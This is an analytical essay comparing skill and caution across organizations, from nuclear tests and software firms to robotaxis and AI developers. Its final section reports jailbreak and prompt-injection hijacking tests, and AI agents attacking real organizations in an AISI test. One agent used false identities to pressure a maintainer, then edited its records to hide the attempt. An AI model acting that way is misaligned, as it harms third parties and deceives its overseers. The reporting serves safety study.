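The designers of the bomb used in the Castle Bravo test misunderstood its physics, an error that better maintenance or stricter discipline would not have prevented. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested this new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says the lab's scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, and other accounts give 5 or 6, but the actual figure was 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers had not realized how much a new lithium-based fuel would add to the explosion.

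Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 residents of nearby islands received excessive radiation. The fallout also reached American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The underestimate does not explain all of this harm, since a 6-megaton explosion would also have produced fallout.

Los Alamos was able to underestimate Castle Bravo's yield because it was among the very few organizations that could attempt to build such a bomb. Its skill also made the error much larger in absolute terms. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the explosion at 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. If the designers expected 6 megatons, the unpredicted part of the yield equaled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. The same proportional error with a Hiroshima-sized bomb would have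 added the power of only one and a half such bombs.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) looked for early signs of trouble after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In January 2001, India's defense secretary visited a factory that made short-range Milan missiles. Staff showed him a missile with a live conventional warhead and connected electrical circuits. The plant manager accidentally touched the start button, and the missile killed the program's quality control officer. The missile was not nuclear, but the accident was a basic failure of competence.

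Two false alarms in Pakistan have more to do with short warning times than with developer competence. In 1988 an ammunition depot blew up near Rawalpindi, and some officials feared that India had attacked. In May 1998, just before Pakistan's nuclear tests, intelligence officers told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to strike the test site. The officers may have misidentified an aircraft, which better radar would help prevent, but they may instead have invented or exaggerated the threat to push him into testing.

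Sagan also found that neither country had an independent regulator able to force its weapons organizations to learn from mistakes. Neither had a program to screen staff for drug use, mental illness and other signs of unreliability. In the United States, such a program removed 2.5% to 5% of previously approved people from nuclear duties each year. These findings describe 2001, and both countries may have changed their practices since.

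In Perrow's terms, the South Asian arsenals are simpler than the superpowers' were but more tightly coupled. They are much smaller, and Sagan reported that India, and probably Pakistan, did not normally keep nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime. Keeping warheads and missiles apart works much like the removable cores in early American bombs.

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. The National Security Archive notes that the incident was not nuclear but could have led to a wider conflict. Pakistan did not fire back. The incident does not settle the debate between Sagan and Waltz, because Sagan's theory predicts such mistakes and Waltz's predicts restraint like Pakistan's. India was also hardly a new nuclear state, since it had had nuclear technology for nearly half a century by then.

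Very little is publicly known about how North Korea handles its nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimbala (2017) warns against relying too heavily on the Cold War, arguing that the standard theories leave out important parts of the problem and that regional rivalries among several nuclear states may work differently.

### A record with no accidental explosions

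No country is known to have had an accidental nuclear explosion. This seems to favor Waltz, but it is much weaker evidence about new nuclear states than about old ones, because small arsenals provide fewer opportunities for an accident. Waltz put the American arsenal at 10,000 warheads in 1981. Suppose one country keeps 10,000 weapons for 30 years, another keeps 100 for the same period, and neither has an accidental explosion. The large country's record would be very surprising if the yearly chance of an explosion per weapon were above about 1 in 100,000. The small country's record would be equally surprising only if the chance were above about 1 in 1,000, so its weapons could be 100 times as dangerous and the two records could still look the same.

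Even this comparison does not distinguish a bomb in a bunker from one on a patrolling aircraft. The United States had so many near misses partly because it kept sealed-pit weapons on bombers and missiles on alert. It also disclosed more near misses than secretive states do. A less skilled state that keeps a few unassembled weapons in storage may have a lower risk of an accidental explosion, even if its staff make more mistakes each time they handle a weapon.

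The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. That gives governments good reason to take Sagan seriously, but it does not make his theory more likely to be true. Because Sagan predicts that organizations will fail "someday", no number of safe years could prove him wrong.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan recommends that the United States and Russia become more like some of the newer nuclear states, with small arsenals, disassembled weapons and civilian control of warheads. He supports sharing safety technology with new nuclear states, but only if it does not make their weapons quicker to use. Otherwise, he warns, they might believe that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. This would be risk compensation. The Joint Chiefs made a similar mistake in 1958, when they trusted the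 controls on sealed-pit bombs while the Strategic Air Command was preparing to fly the bombs around the clock.

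## Software reliability compared across firms

Software companies' records are a better test of whether fast organizations are also accurate than records of nuclear weapons or laboratory accidents, although most of the mistakes they contain harm no one. Software companies make thousands of small mistakes, record many of them, and know how much code they have written. Nuclear weapons accidents are too rare for a fair comparison between countries, and laboratories seldom record how much hazardous work they do.

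### Defects and process maturity

A defect is a flaw in a program's specification, design or code that stops the program from doing its job. Defect density is the number of defects per 1,000 lines of code, so it is an error rate with lines of code as the unit of work. This unit is crude because it can make a program look safer just for being longer. If two teams write programs that do the same job and each leaves 10 defects, the team that uses 10,000 lines has a defect density of 1, while the team that uses 20,000 has a density of 0.5.

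Process maturity is the extent to which an organization standardizes its work, measures the results and uses the measurements to improve. Most studies rate it on the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a five-level scale from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. At level 1, success depends mostly on individual effort, while at level 5 the organization uses its own data to keep improving its methods. The rating covers procedures, so researchers have to check whether highly rated organizations write better software.

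*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products from one major IT firm. Products made with more mature processes were of higher quality. The stricter procedures saved more effort than they took, because there were fewer defects to fix, so the products required less work overall and were delivered faster.

*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier conference paper apparently about the same products, gives the size of the saving: a 1% improvement in quality cut development time by 0.45% and effort by 0.61%. If this relation held for much larger improvements, doubling quality would cut development time by 27% and effort by 34%, before counting the time and effort required by the stricter procedures. The paper also found that greater maturity reduced the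 defects customers found in testing mainly by reducing the defects developers had made earlier, so a firm could not make up for careless work with more testing at the end.

These results agree with the experiment in Indian textile mills, where catching mistakes early also saved rework. But the software studies are weaker evidence of cause and effect. All 30 products came from one division, which wrote 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996. While the division improved its procedures, its staff also gained experience and its tools probably got better. Even at this firm, quality improved by less with each new initiative.

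### Fewer defects, or fewer severe ones

A lower defect density makes software safer only if the severe defects fall too. A nine-year quality program at Hewlett-Packard reduced defect density to a sixth of its former level but critical and serious defects only to two-fifths of theirs, according to *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011). If the company had begun with 600 defects, 100 of them severe, it would have ended with 100 defects, 40 of them severe, and the drop in total defects would have overstated the gain in safety.

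Harter and colleagues found that defects at another firm became less likely to be severe as the firm rose from CMM level 1 to level 5. They examined 7,545 defects in an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code, which the firm developed over 20 years. The benefit was greatest in large or complex projects and smaller where the requirements were unclear. This limit matters for new technologies, because their developers often can't say in advance exactly what a safe product should do.

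Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in four organizations. They found that most of the factors thought to affect effort, quality and delivery time had less influence in these projects than earlier research suggested. All 37 had the top CMM rating, however, so the study included no projects with lower ratings for comparison.

### Defect rates by country

Cusumano, MacCormack and colleagues (2003), in *A Global Survey of Software Development Practices*, collected data on 104 completed projects at firms including Hitachi, Infosys, Microsoft and Siemens. They counted the defects reported in the first 12 months after delivery, and measured speed by lines of code per programmer per month. eWeek gives the final medians:

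| Region | Projects | Lines per programmer-month | Defects per 1,000 lines | Defects per programmer-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 27 | 469 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Europe and other | 22 | 436 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| India | 24 | 209 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| United States | 31 | 270 | 0.40 | 1.3 |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the median amount of code written in a year by the median defect density. Japanese programmers were the fastest and the most accurate. European programmers produced about 40% fewer defects per line than Americans, but they wrote so much more code that the two groups' yearly defect totals were nearly the same.

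An early draft of the survey gave much lower defect rates because the researchers had treated blank answers as zeros. eWeek reports that the corrected median for all projects was five times as high. Treating blanks as zeros is the same mistake as judging a laboratory safe because it reports no accidents.

Skill may explain only part of the gap between countries. In the survey, 44% of the Japanese projects needed high reliability, compared with 26% of the American ones, so Japanese managers may have worked harder to remove defects because their customers demanded it. Cusumano and colleagues also recruited firms through industry contacts and warned that well-managed projects were probably more likely to take part. Formal procedures alone can't explain the gap either, since every Indian project wrote and reviewed detailed designs, yet the median Indian defect rate was 13 times Japan's.

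In *The Puzzle of Japanese Software* (Communications of the ACM), Cusumano notes that the Japanese firms sold few software products abroad and suggests that their low defect rates may reflect a rigid style of work with too little experimentation. If so, a developer with a very low error rate could also be limited in what it can achieve. But he gives other possible reasons for the weak exports, including Japan's attachment to mainframe computers and the incompatible standards of its computer makers.

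### Do teams that release often fail less?

Modern software firms may change a live product many times a day. Since 2013, a research program now called DORA, part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software workers on how often they release changes and how often the changes fail. Its early surveys suggested that frequent small releases were more reliable than rare large ones. Many managers had believed the opposite and kept releases rare because they considered them dangerous.

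DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the latest edition of its annual report, draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July of that year. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that teams make only because something has already gone wrong. Circei (2026), who runs a company that sells software measurement tools, reports that DORA has decided not to run a survey or publish an annual report in 2026.

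DORA sorted software teams into seven types. Two of these types, which together make up 40% of teams according to cusy's *DORA Report 2025*, deliver both quickly and reliably. Another 15% of teams work reliably at a deliberate pace, and at least one type is both slow and unstable.

Comparisons of release failure rates also have to account for the number of releases. Suppose one team makes 1,000 small releases a year and 2% fail, while another bundles the same work into 10 large releases and 30% fail. The first team has the lower failure rate but 20 failures to the second team's 3. Its failures will probably be smaller and easier to trace, because each release contains a hundredth as much new code. The first team therefore looks safer by failure rate but not by number of failures, and neither figure measures how much harm users suffered.

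### What AI coding tools changed

In 2024, DORA found that teams using more AI had lower throughput (its term for speed) and more instability. By 2025, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. RedMonk (2025) reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

If AI let a team release 10% more often but raised the share of its releases that failed from 5% to 6%, the team would have 32% more failures, because the two increases multiply. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because firms always feel pressure to move faster and stability comes second. His explanation is partly about a lack of caution, since a team could spend the time it saves on checking.

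DORA calls AI an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of good organizations and the problems of bad ones. Its report describes an AI trial at Adidas in which teams that could test and release their software independently became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied to a slow central system gained little or nothing. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, says stability often falls when the foundations are weak. A team that adopts AI tools without those foundations is like the slow developer in the earlier example, which received advanced results but kept its old habits.

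The survey can't prove that AI caused either change. Each person answers only once, so the results can't show whether AI made teams less stable or unstable teams turned to AI for help. Ambitious teams may also adopt new tools early and attempt harder changes. The same person usually reports on AI use, speed and failures, and someone pleased with the team may give flattering answers on all three. Teams also can't report failures they never noticed. Comparing one year's survey with the next doesn't solve these problems, because DORA may have reached different people and the tools had improved between surveys.

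*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyzes automatic records of 22 million runs of software-building and testing systems from August 2026. At the start of the year, AI-written code had been overwhelming these systems with oversized changes and broken builds. By August, success rates on teams' main versions had recovered from a five-year low and developers were fixing failures sooner, but most teams still weren't delivering faster. More work was waiting for people to review and combine it.

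In the automatic records, reliability improved but speed did not, which is nearly the reverse of what the 2025 survey found. The two sources measure different things, since a failed build usually never reaches a user, and the automatic records come from one supplier's customers. Still, the instability DORA found may have been a stage in learning to use the tools.

### CrowdStrike's missing input

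A firm whose software rarely fails can still cause an enormous failure. On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike was a leading firm in its field, which is why so many important organizations had installed its program.

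CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse certain channels through which Windows programs communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code that ran it supplied only 20.

The mismatch caused no crashes for five months because the detection rules that CrowdStrike used in testing and first sent out accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. On July 19, the company sent out a rule that required a particular value. The program tried to read the 21st input, went past the end of its list and crashed. Because it ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, it crashed the whole computer.

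Several checks might have caught the error. A tool that inspected new rules approved this one because the tool was also written for 21 inputs. The company had tested the new feature under heavy load, but only with a rule that accepted anything in the last position. It did not test each later rule inside the program that would run it. The program also lacked a bounds check, a routine safeguard against reading beyond the end of a list.

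CrowdStrike attributes the crash to a combination of these problems, which fits normal accident theory, although a bounds check alone would have prevented it. The company's skilled engineers had made an elementary mistake and had not looked for it. They added the check within a week, which suggests that they had been able to do so earlier.

The disaster was so large for a different reason, which is that CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once without first trying it on a small group. If it had begun with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and stopped when they failed, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates. Security companies have a reason to hurry, because customers remain exposed to a new kind of attack until the update arrives.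 Releasing to everyone at once was therefore mainly a choice between speed and safety, so it reflects the company's caution more than its competence.

A skilled firm can crash more computers than a clumsy one because its skill attracts more customers. Suppose the skilled firm's software protects 8.5 million computers and 1 in 10,000 of its updates is faulty, while the clumsy firm's protects 10,000 computers and 1 in 100 of its updates is faulty. If a faulty update crashes every computer running the software, an update from the skilled firm is 100 times less likely to crash a given customer's computer. But it crashes 850 computers on average, compared with 100 for the clumsy firm.

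Moving those customers to 850 clumsy firms would be worse on average, with 85,000 crashes per round of updates, but it would make a simultaneous failure far less likely. A hospital whose computers crashed could send patients to another that used a different supplier. The average customer is better off with the skilled firm, but society may have to worry more about that firm's rare mistakes, particularly if harm grows faster than the number of machines affected.

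### Uber's test car

Driverless cars allow a comparison between firms because software errors can kill people, exposure can be measured in miles driven, and several developers have tested similar cars in the same cities. Uber was one of the less advanced developers. *The New York Times* reported in March 2018 that its cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between interventions by the human operator, while cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The firms drove on different roads and counted interventions differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

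That month, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

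This was a failure of competence, but Uber had also removed protections against it. It had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, to keep it from interfering with Uber's own system. It had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms. Months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone for much of the trip, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and weak state oversight among the contributing factors.

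American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If Uber's cars had driven about 3 million miles by then, average American drivers would have had roughly a 4% chance of a fatal crash over the same distance. One death is therefore a bad sign, but it is too little data to estimate Uber's error rate reliably. The investigation gives stronger reasons to think the program was unsafe.

Uber's lack of skill did not keep it from testing a dangerous technology, because it could buy a Volvo, and a two-ton car is dangerous from the first day of testing. The human operator was supposed to protect the public until the software was good enough, and that protection depended on Uber supervising its staff.

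### Cruise and the missing account

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was carrying passengers in San Francisco in cars without drivers. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

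An ordinary driver who knew that someone was under the car would not have moved it. Cruise's software failed in a situation its engineers had hardly ever seen. In its recall notice, the company estimated that a similar accident with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless fleet had covered only a few million miles, so a good record up to that day would have provided little evidence about this kind of error.

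Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had meant to show officials the full video, but connection problems interrupted it at some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, expecting the video to show it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the accident. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

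A technical error caused the dragging, and Cruise then failed to be candid about it. Better software would have prevented the dragging but might not have changed how managers treated officials. The episode also shows a weakness of crash statistics, which depend on companies' own accounts. Cruise could not hide the collision, because emergency workers had attended it, but it could leave out the dragging, which revealed the most about its software.

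### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo has by far the longest record. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June. The analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on a fair comparison group, since crash rates vary by city and type of road. But the gap is large, and injury crashes are harder to overlook than a worker's exposure to a virus.

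The record is much less informative about deaths. At the national average of 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have at most one fatal crash about one time in six. City streets are slower and usually less deadly than rural roads, which would lower the expected number and weaken the comparison further.

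Waymo also differs from a growing virus laboratory because many of its trips replace trips in human-driven cars. If its injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, it could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose. A laboratory that doubles its experiments usually doesn't replace experiments elsewhere, so its growth adds to the danger even if it is very careful.

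The good average does not cover every setting. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Fortune* reports that several of the cars had entered an area closed for construction and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

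As the models of risk compensation predict, Waymo's success in cities may have led it to expand to freeways, where cars travel faster and a mistake could do more harm. Its cars may also all make the same mistake because they run the same software, just as CrowdStrike's customers all received the same fault. A human driver who misreads a road closure doesn't cause others across the city to misread it. An average crash rate won't reflect this danger until an unusual situation affects many cars at once.

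### Skill, caution and regulation

Regulation alone can't explain why these companies had such different outcomes. Waymo tested cars near Phoenix under broadly the same Arizona rules as Uber, and it carried passengers in San Francisco under the same California authorities as Cruise. Better oversight, such as requiring a second operator, might still have prevented Uber's crash, and California's permit system let the state remove Cruise's cars quickly.

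It's harder to separate skill from caution. Waymo had better software than Uber, by the rough measure of how often drivers had to intervene, but it had also worked on the problem for years longer and had an owner rich enough to wait. Money and time let a company improve its technology, and they also mean it doesn't have to cut corners. Uber was behind technically and used fewer safeguards, much like the laggard in the race models. With so few companies, no statistical method could determine how many crashes were avoided through better engineering and how many through caution.

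Investigations of individual crashes are more informative because they identify specific decisions. Uber's engineers could have kept a second operator in the car while they worked on the software, and Cruise's staff could have told regulators that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Neither step required a technical breakthrough. But recognizing Herzberg as a pedestrian, or detecting a person trapped under a car, was an engineering problem. More caution would have helped only by keeping the cars off the road until someone had fixed it.

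Uber sold its driverless car business in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Waymo's record over 270 million miles covers only a developer that stayed in the business. It leaves out accidents involving Uber's and Cruise's cars, which also shared the roads with people in Tempe and San Francisco.

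## AI developers: skill, safety practice and the gap behind the leaders

Uber combined weak technology with weak safeguards, and some people expect careless AI companies to do the same. They think the most reckless companies will also be the least competent, so they will never build anything powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, reject this reassurance. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down known flaws in the 737 MAX's flight controls, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were giants in competitive industries and still are. Their AI example is Elon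 Musk's company xAI, which, according to a July 2025 headline, won a US Defense Department contract while a version of its chatbot, Grok, was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

These cases show that a reckless company can be competent, but they don't show how often recklessness and incompetence go together. Yudkowsky and Soares chose famous companies that had survived their scandals, and a list of careless firms that went bankrupt early would suggest that reckless companies are incompetent. Volkswagen and Boeing had also grown large through decades of good engineering before their scandals. Boeing's conduct may also have hurt its business, since Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025.

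The headline about xAI's contract is weak evidence of skill, because a contract shows only that a customer was willing to buy. Grok 4, released the same month, is better evidence because it ranked near the top of several public tests of ability.

Even if reckless companies were usually incompetent, they could still do harm if they could build a dangerous system or get one from someone else. Whether they can depends on how far behind the leaders they are and how quickly capabilities spread.

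### Safety grades and capability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling superhuman AI. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best on the American school scale, from F (0 points) to A (4 points). Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

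The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published capability scores at about the same time in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table shows these scores beside the safety grades for the four companies that appear in both sources. PortBench tests the ability to rewrite software tools in another programming language, and CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles.

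| Company | Safety grade | Model tested | PortBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Mythos Preview | 80% | 66% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-5.5 | 78% | 71% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | GLM-5.2 | 42% | 39% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | V4 Pro | 44% | 32% |

The two companies with the more capable models also have much better safety grades. Of the other five, Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI and Mistral an F.

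The pattern has exceptions. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI. Since the previous edition, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh place, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. The index leaves out Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that in July released a model with stronger hacking skills than GLM-5.2.

AI companies don't seem to become more careful as they get stronger, though stronger companies may be more careful than weaker ones. AI capabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute had graded before, four received a lower overall grade and only one a higher grade. Some of this may be due to a new panel member and two added indicators. But the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to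 pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

Even the best grades are poor. No company received more than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superhuman AI.

Reporting bias affects the index as it affects laboratory records. The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the five with the highest scores. xAI's grade fell in the first edition for which it didn't answer. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because one indicator gives credit for it. Another gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The institute says that it often can't tell poor practice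 from secrecy, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Its grades therefore measure how much caution companies show in public and are weak evidence of their error rates.

### Grok's failures

xAI's errors are unusually visible because Grok posts on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorization. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. Around the start of 2026, Grok turned photographs of real women and children into sexualized images at users' request, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

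The two failures in 2025 suggest poor control over changes to a live product, which is a basic skill for a software company. The images look more like a failure of caution, since anyone launching a tool that edits photographs of real people could have foreseen this use. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It also found that xAI had no procedure for linking failed danger tests to release decisions.

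xAI is therefore evidence against the reassurance about reckless companies, because it was good at building models and bad at controlling them. But the harm from these failures was limited by what Grok could do, which in these cases was to write posts and edit pictures.

### Which models give in to misuse

Weaker developers' models seem easier to misuse. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, using a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%.

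CAISI also tested the models as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

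CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, has a stake in the results because its job includes advancing American leadership in AI. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced them, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's methods can also put Chinese models at a disadvantage. In the safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran with all of their makers' filters. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any extra protection that the companies' own services might provide, and acknowledged that testing those services might give different results. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the companies' skill, but a fairer test of the danger, because anyone can download these models and run them the same way.

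CAISI has also published results that favor Chinese developers. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most overtly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It also refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack on a web browser's software without an openly malicious purpose.

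In July 2026, F5, a company that sells security products, found wide differences in how well Chinese models resisted jailbreaks and similar attacks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81 on its scale, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 74 and GLM-5.2 scored 47. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 93. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable freely downloadable model when it came out, so capability is a poor guide to resistance within this group. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2 relatively resistant, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the attacks used.

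On the whole, the evidence suggests that models from the leading American developers resist misuse better than other developers' models, though how much better is uncertain. It doesn't show that the other developers lack the skill to do the same. Some of them may have chosen not to, because training a model to refuse takes time and can make it less useful.

### When the strongest models misbehave

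A model that refuses malicious requests may still do harm that nobody asked for, and the most serious known cases of this in 2026 involved the leading developers. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* cites two that the companies disclosed themselves. OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three companies.

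The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the most experienced testers of AI models, then had its own incident while testing models' hacking skills. The agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were turned off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. From July 25 to 28, agents in 10 of 122 attempts took action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), none succeeded and, as far as AISI knew, no one was harmed.

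Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a case in which Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintained a real software project, created false identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI discovered the problem when its general monitoring detected unusual network traffic.

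AISI was partly at fault because it had chosen the permissive test conditions. It had also had a warning in April, when, according to its list of publications, an agent in a supposedly closed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff despite countermeasures. AISI strengthened its security after the July incident. Like the CDC laboratories, it was a skilled organization whose precautions were inadequate in work that few others could do.

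Calculating an error rate for Mythos 5 from the 17 actions would require the number of attempts by each model. The actions also do not show that weaker developers' models behave better, because AISI concentrates on the most advanced models, monitors its tests and publishes its mistakes. A developer without such monitoring might never notice a similar incident.

However, some evidence suggests that this kind of misbehavior can increase as models improve. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had presumably gained experience between these models, so its ability to control models had not improved as much as its ability to build them.

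### Why a leader's mistake matters more

Mythos 5's attack failed because a person refused to approve its code. A more capable model may be harder to stop. The Future of Life Institute reports that an earlier Anthropic system, also called Mythos, found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser. It wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50.

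AISI measures such skills on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

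Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. We can conclude from this with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 78%. The conditions favored the attacker, since AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and its ranges have generally lacked active defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organizations to reassess their defenses.

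A low rate of misbehavior may not make up for this much ability. For example, if a weak model attempts an unsanctioned attack in 8% of runs and succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it breaks into a real network in about 1 run in 1,250. If a strong model attempts an attack in only 2% of runs but succeeds in 90% of its attempts, it breaks in about 1 run in 56, more than 20 times as often. These numbers are invented, but one company's models did go from no successes on Zero Energy to succeeding every time within a few months.

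### How many months behind

If the leading AI developers are the most dangerous today, slower ones might be harmless for a long time. The best evidence on this comes from tests of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies and trail the best American models, whose weights are secret.

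CAISI estimates the gap by treating models like students taking an exam. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of many models on many tasks. An evaluator can then match a model to the earlier American model with the same θ and count the months between their release dates.

CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

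Other measurements from mid-2026 put the lag at between two and eight months:

| Model | Source of estimate | Skills measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Tests chosen by DeepSeek | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
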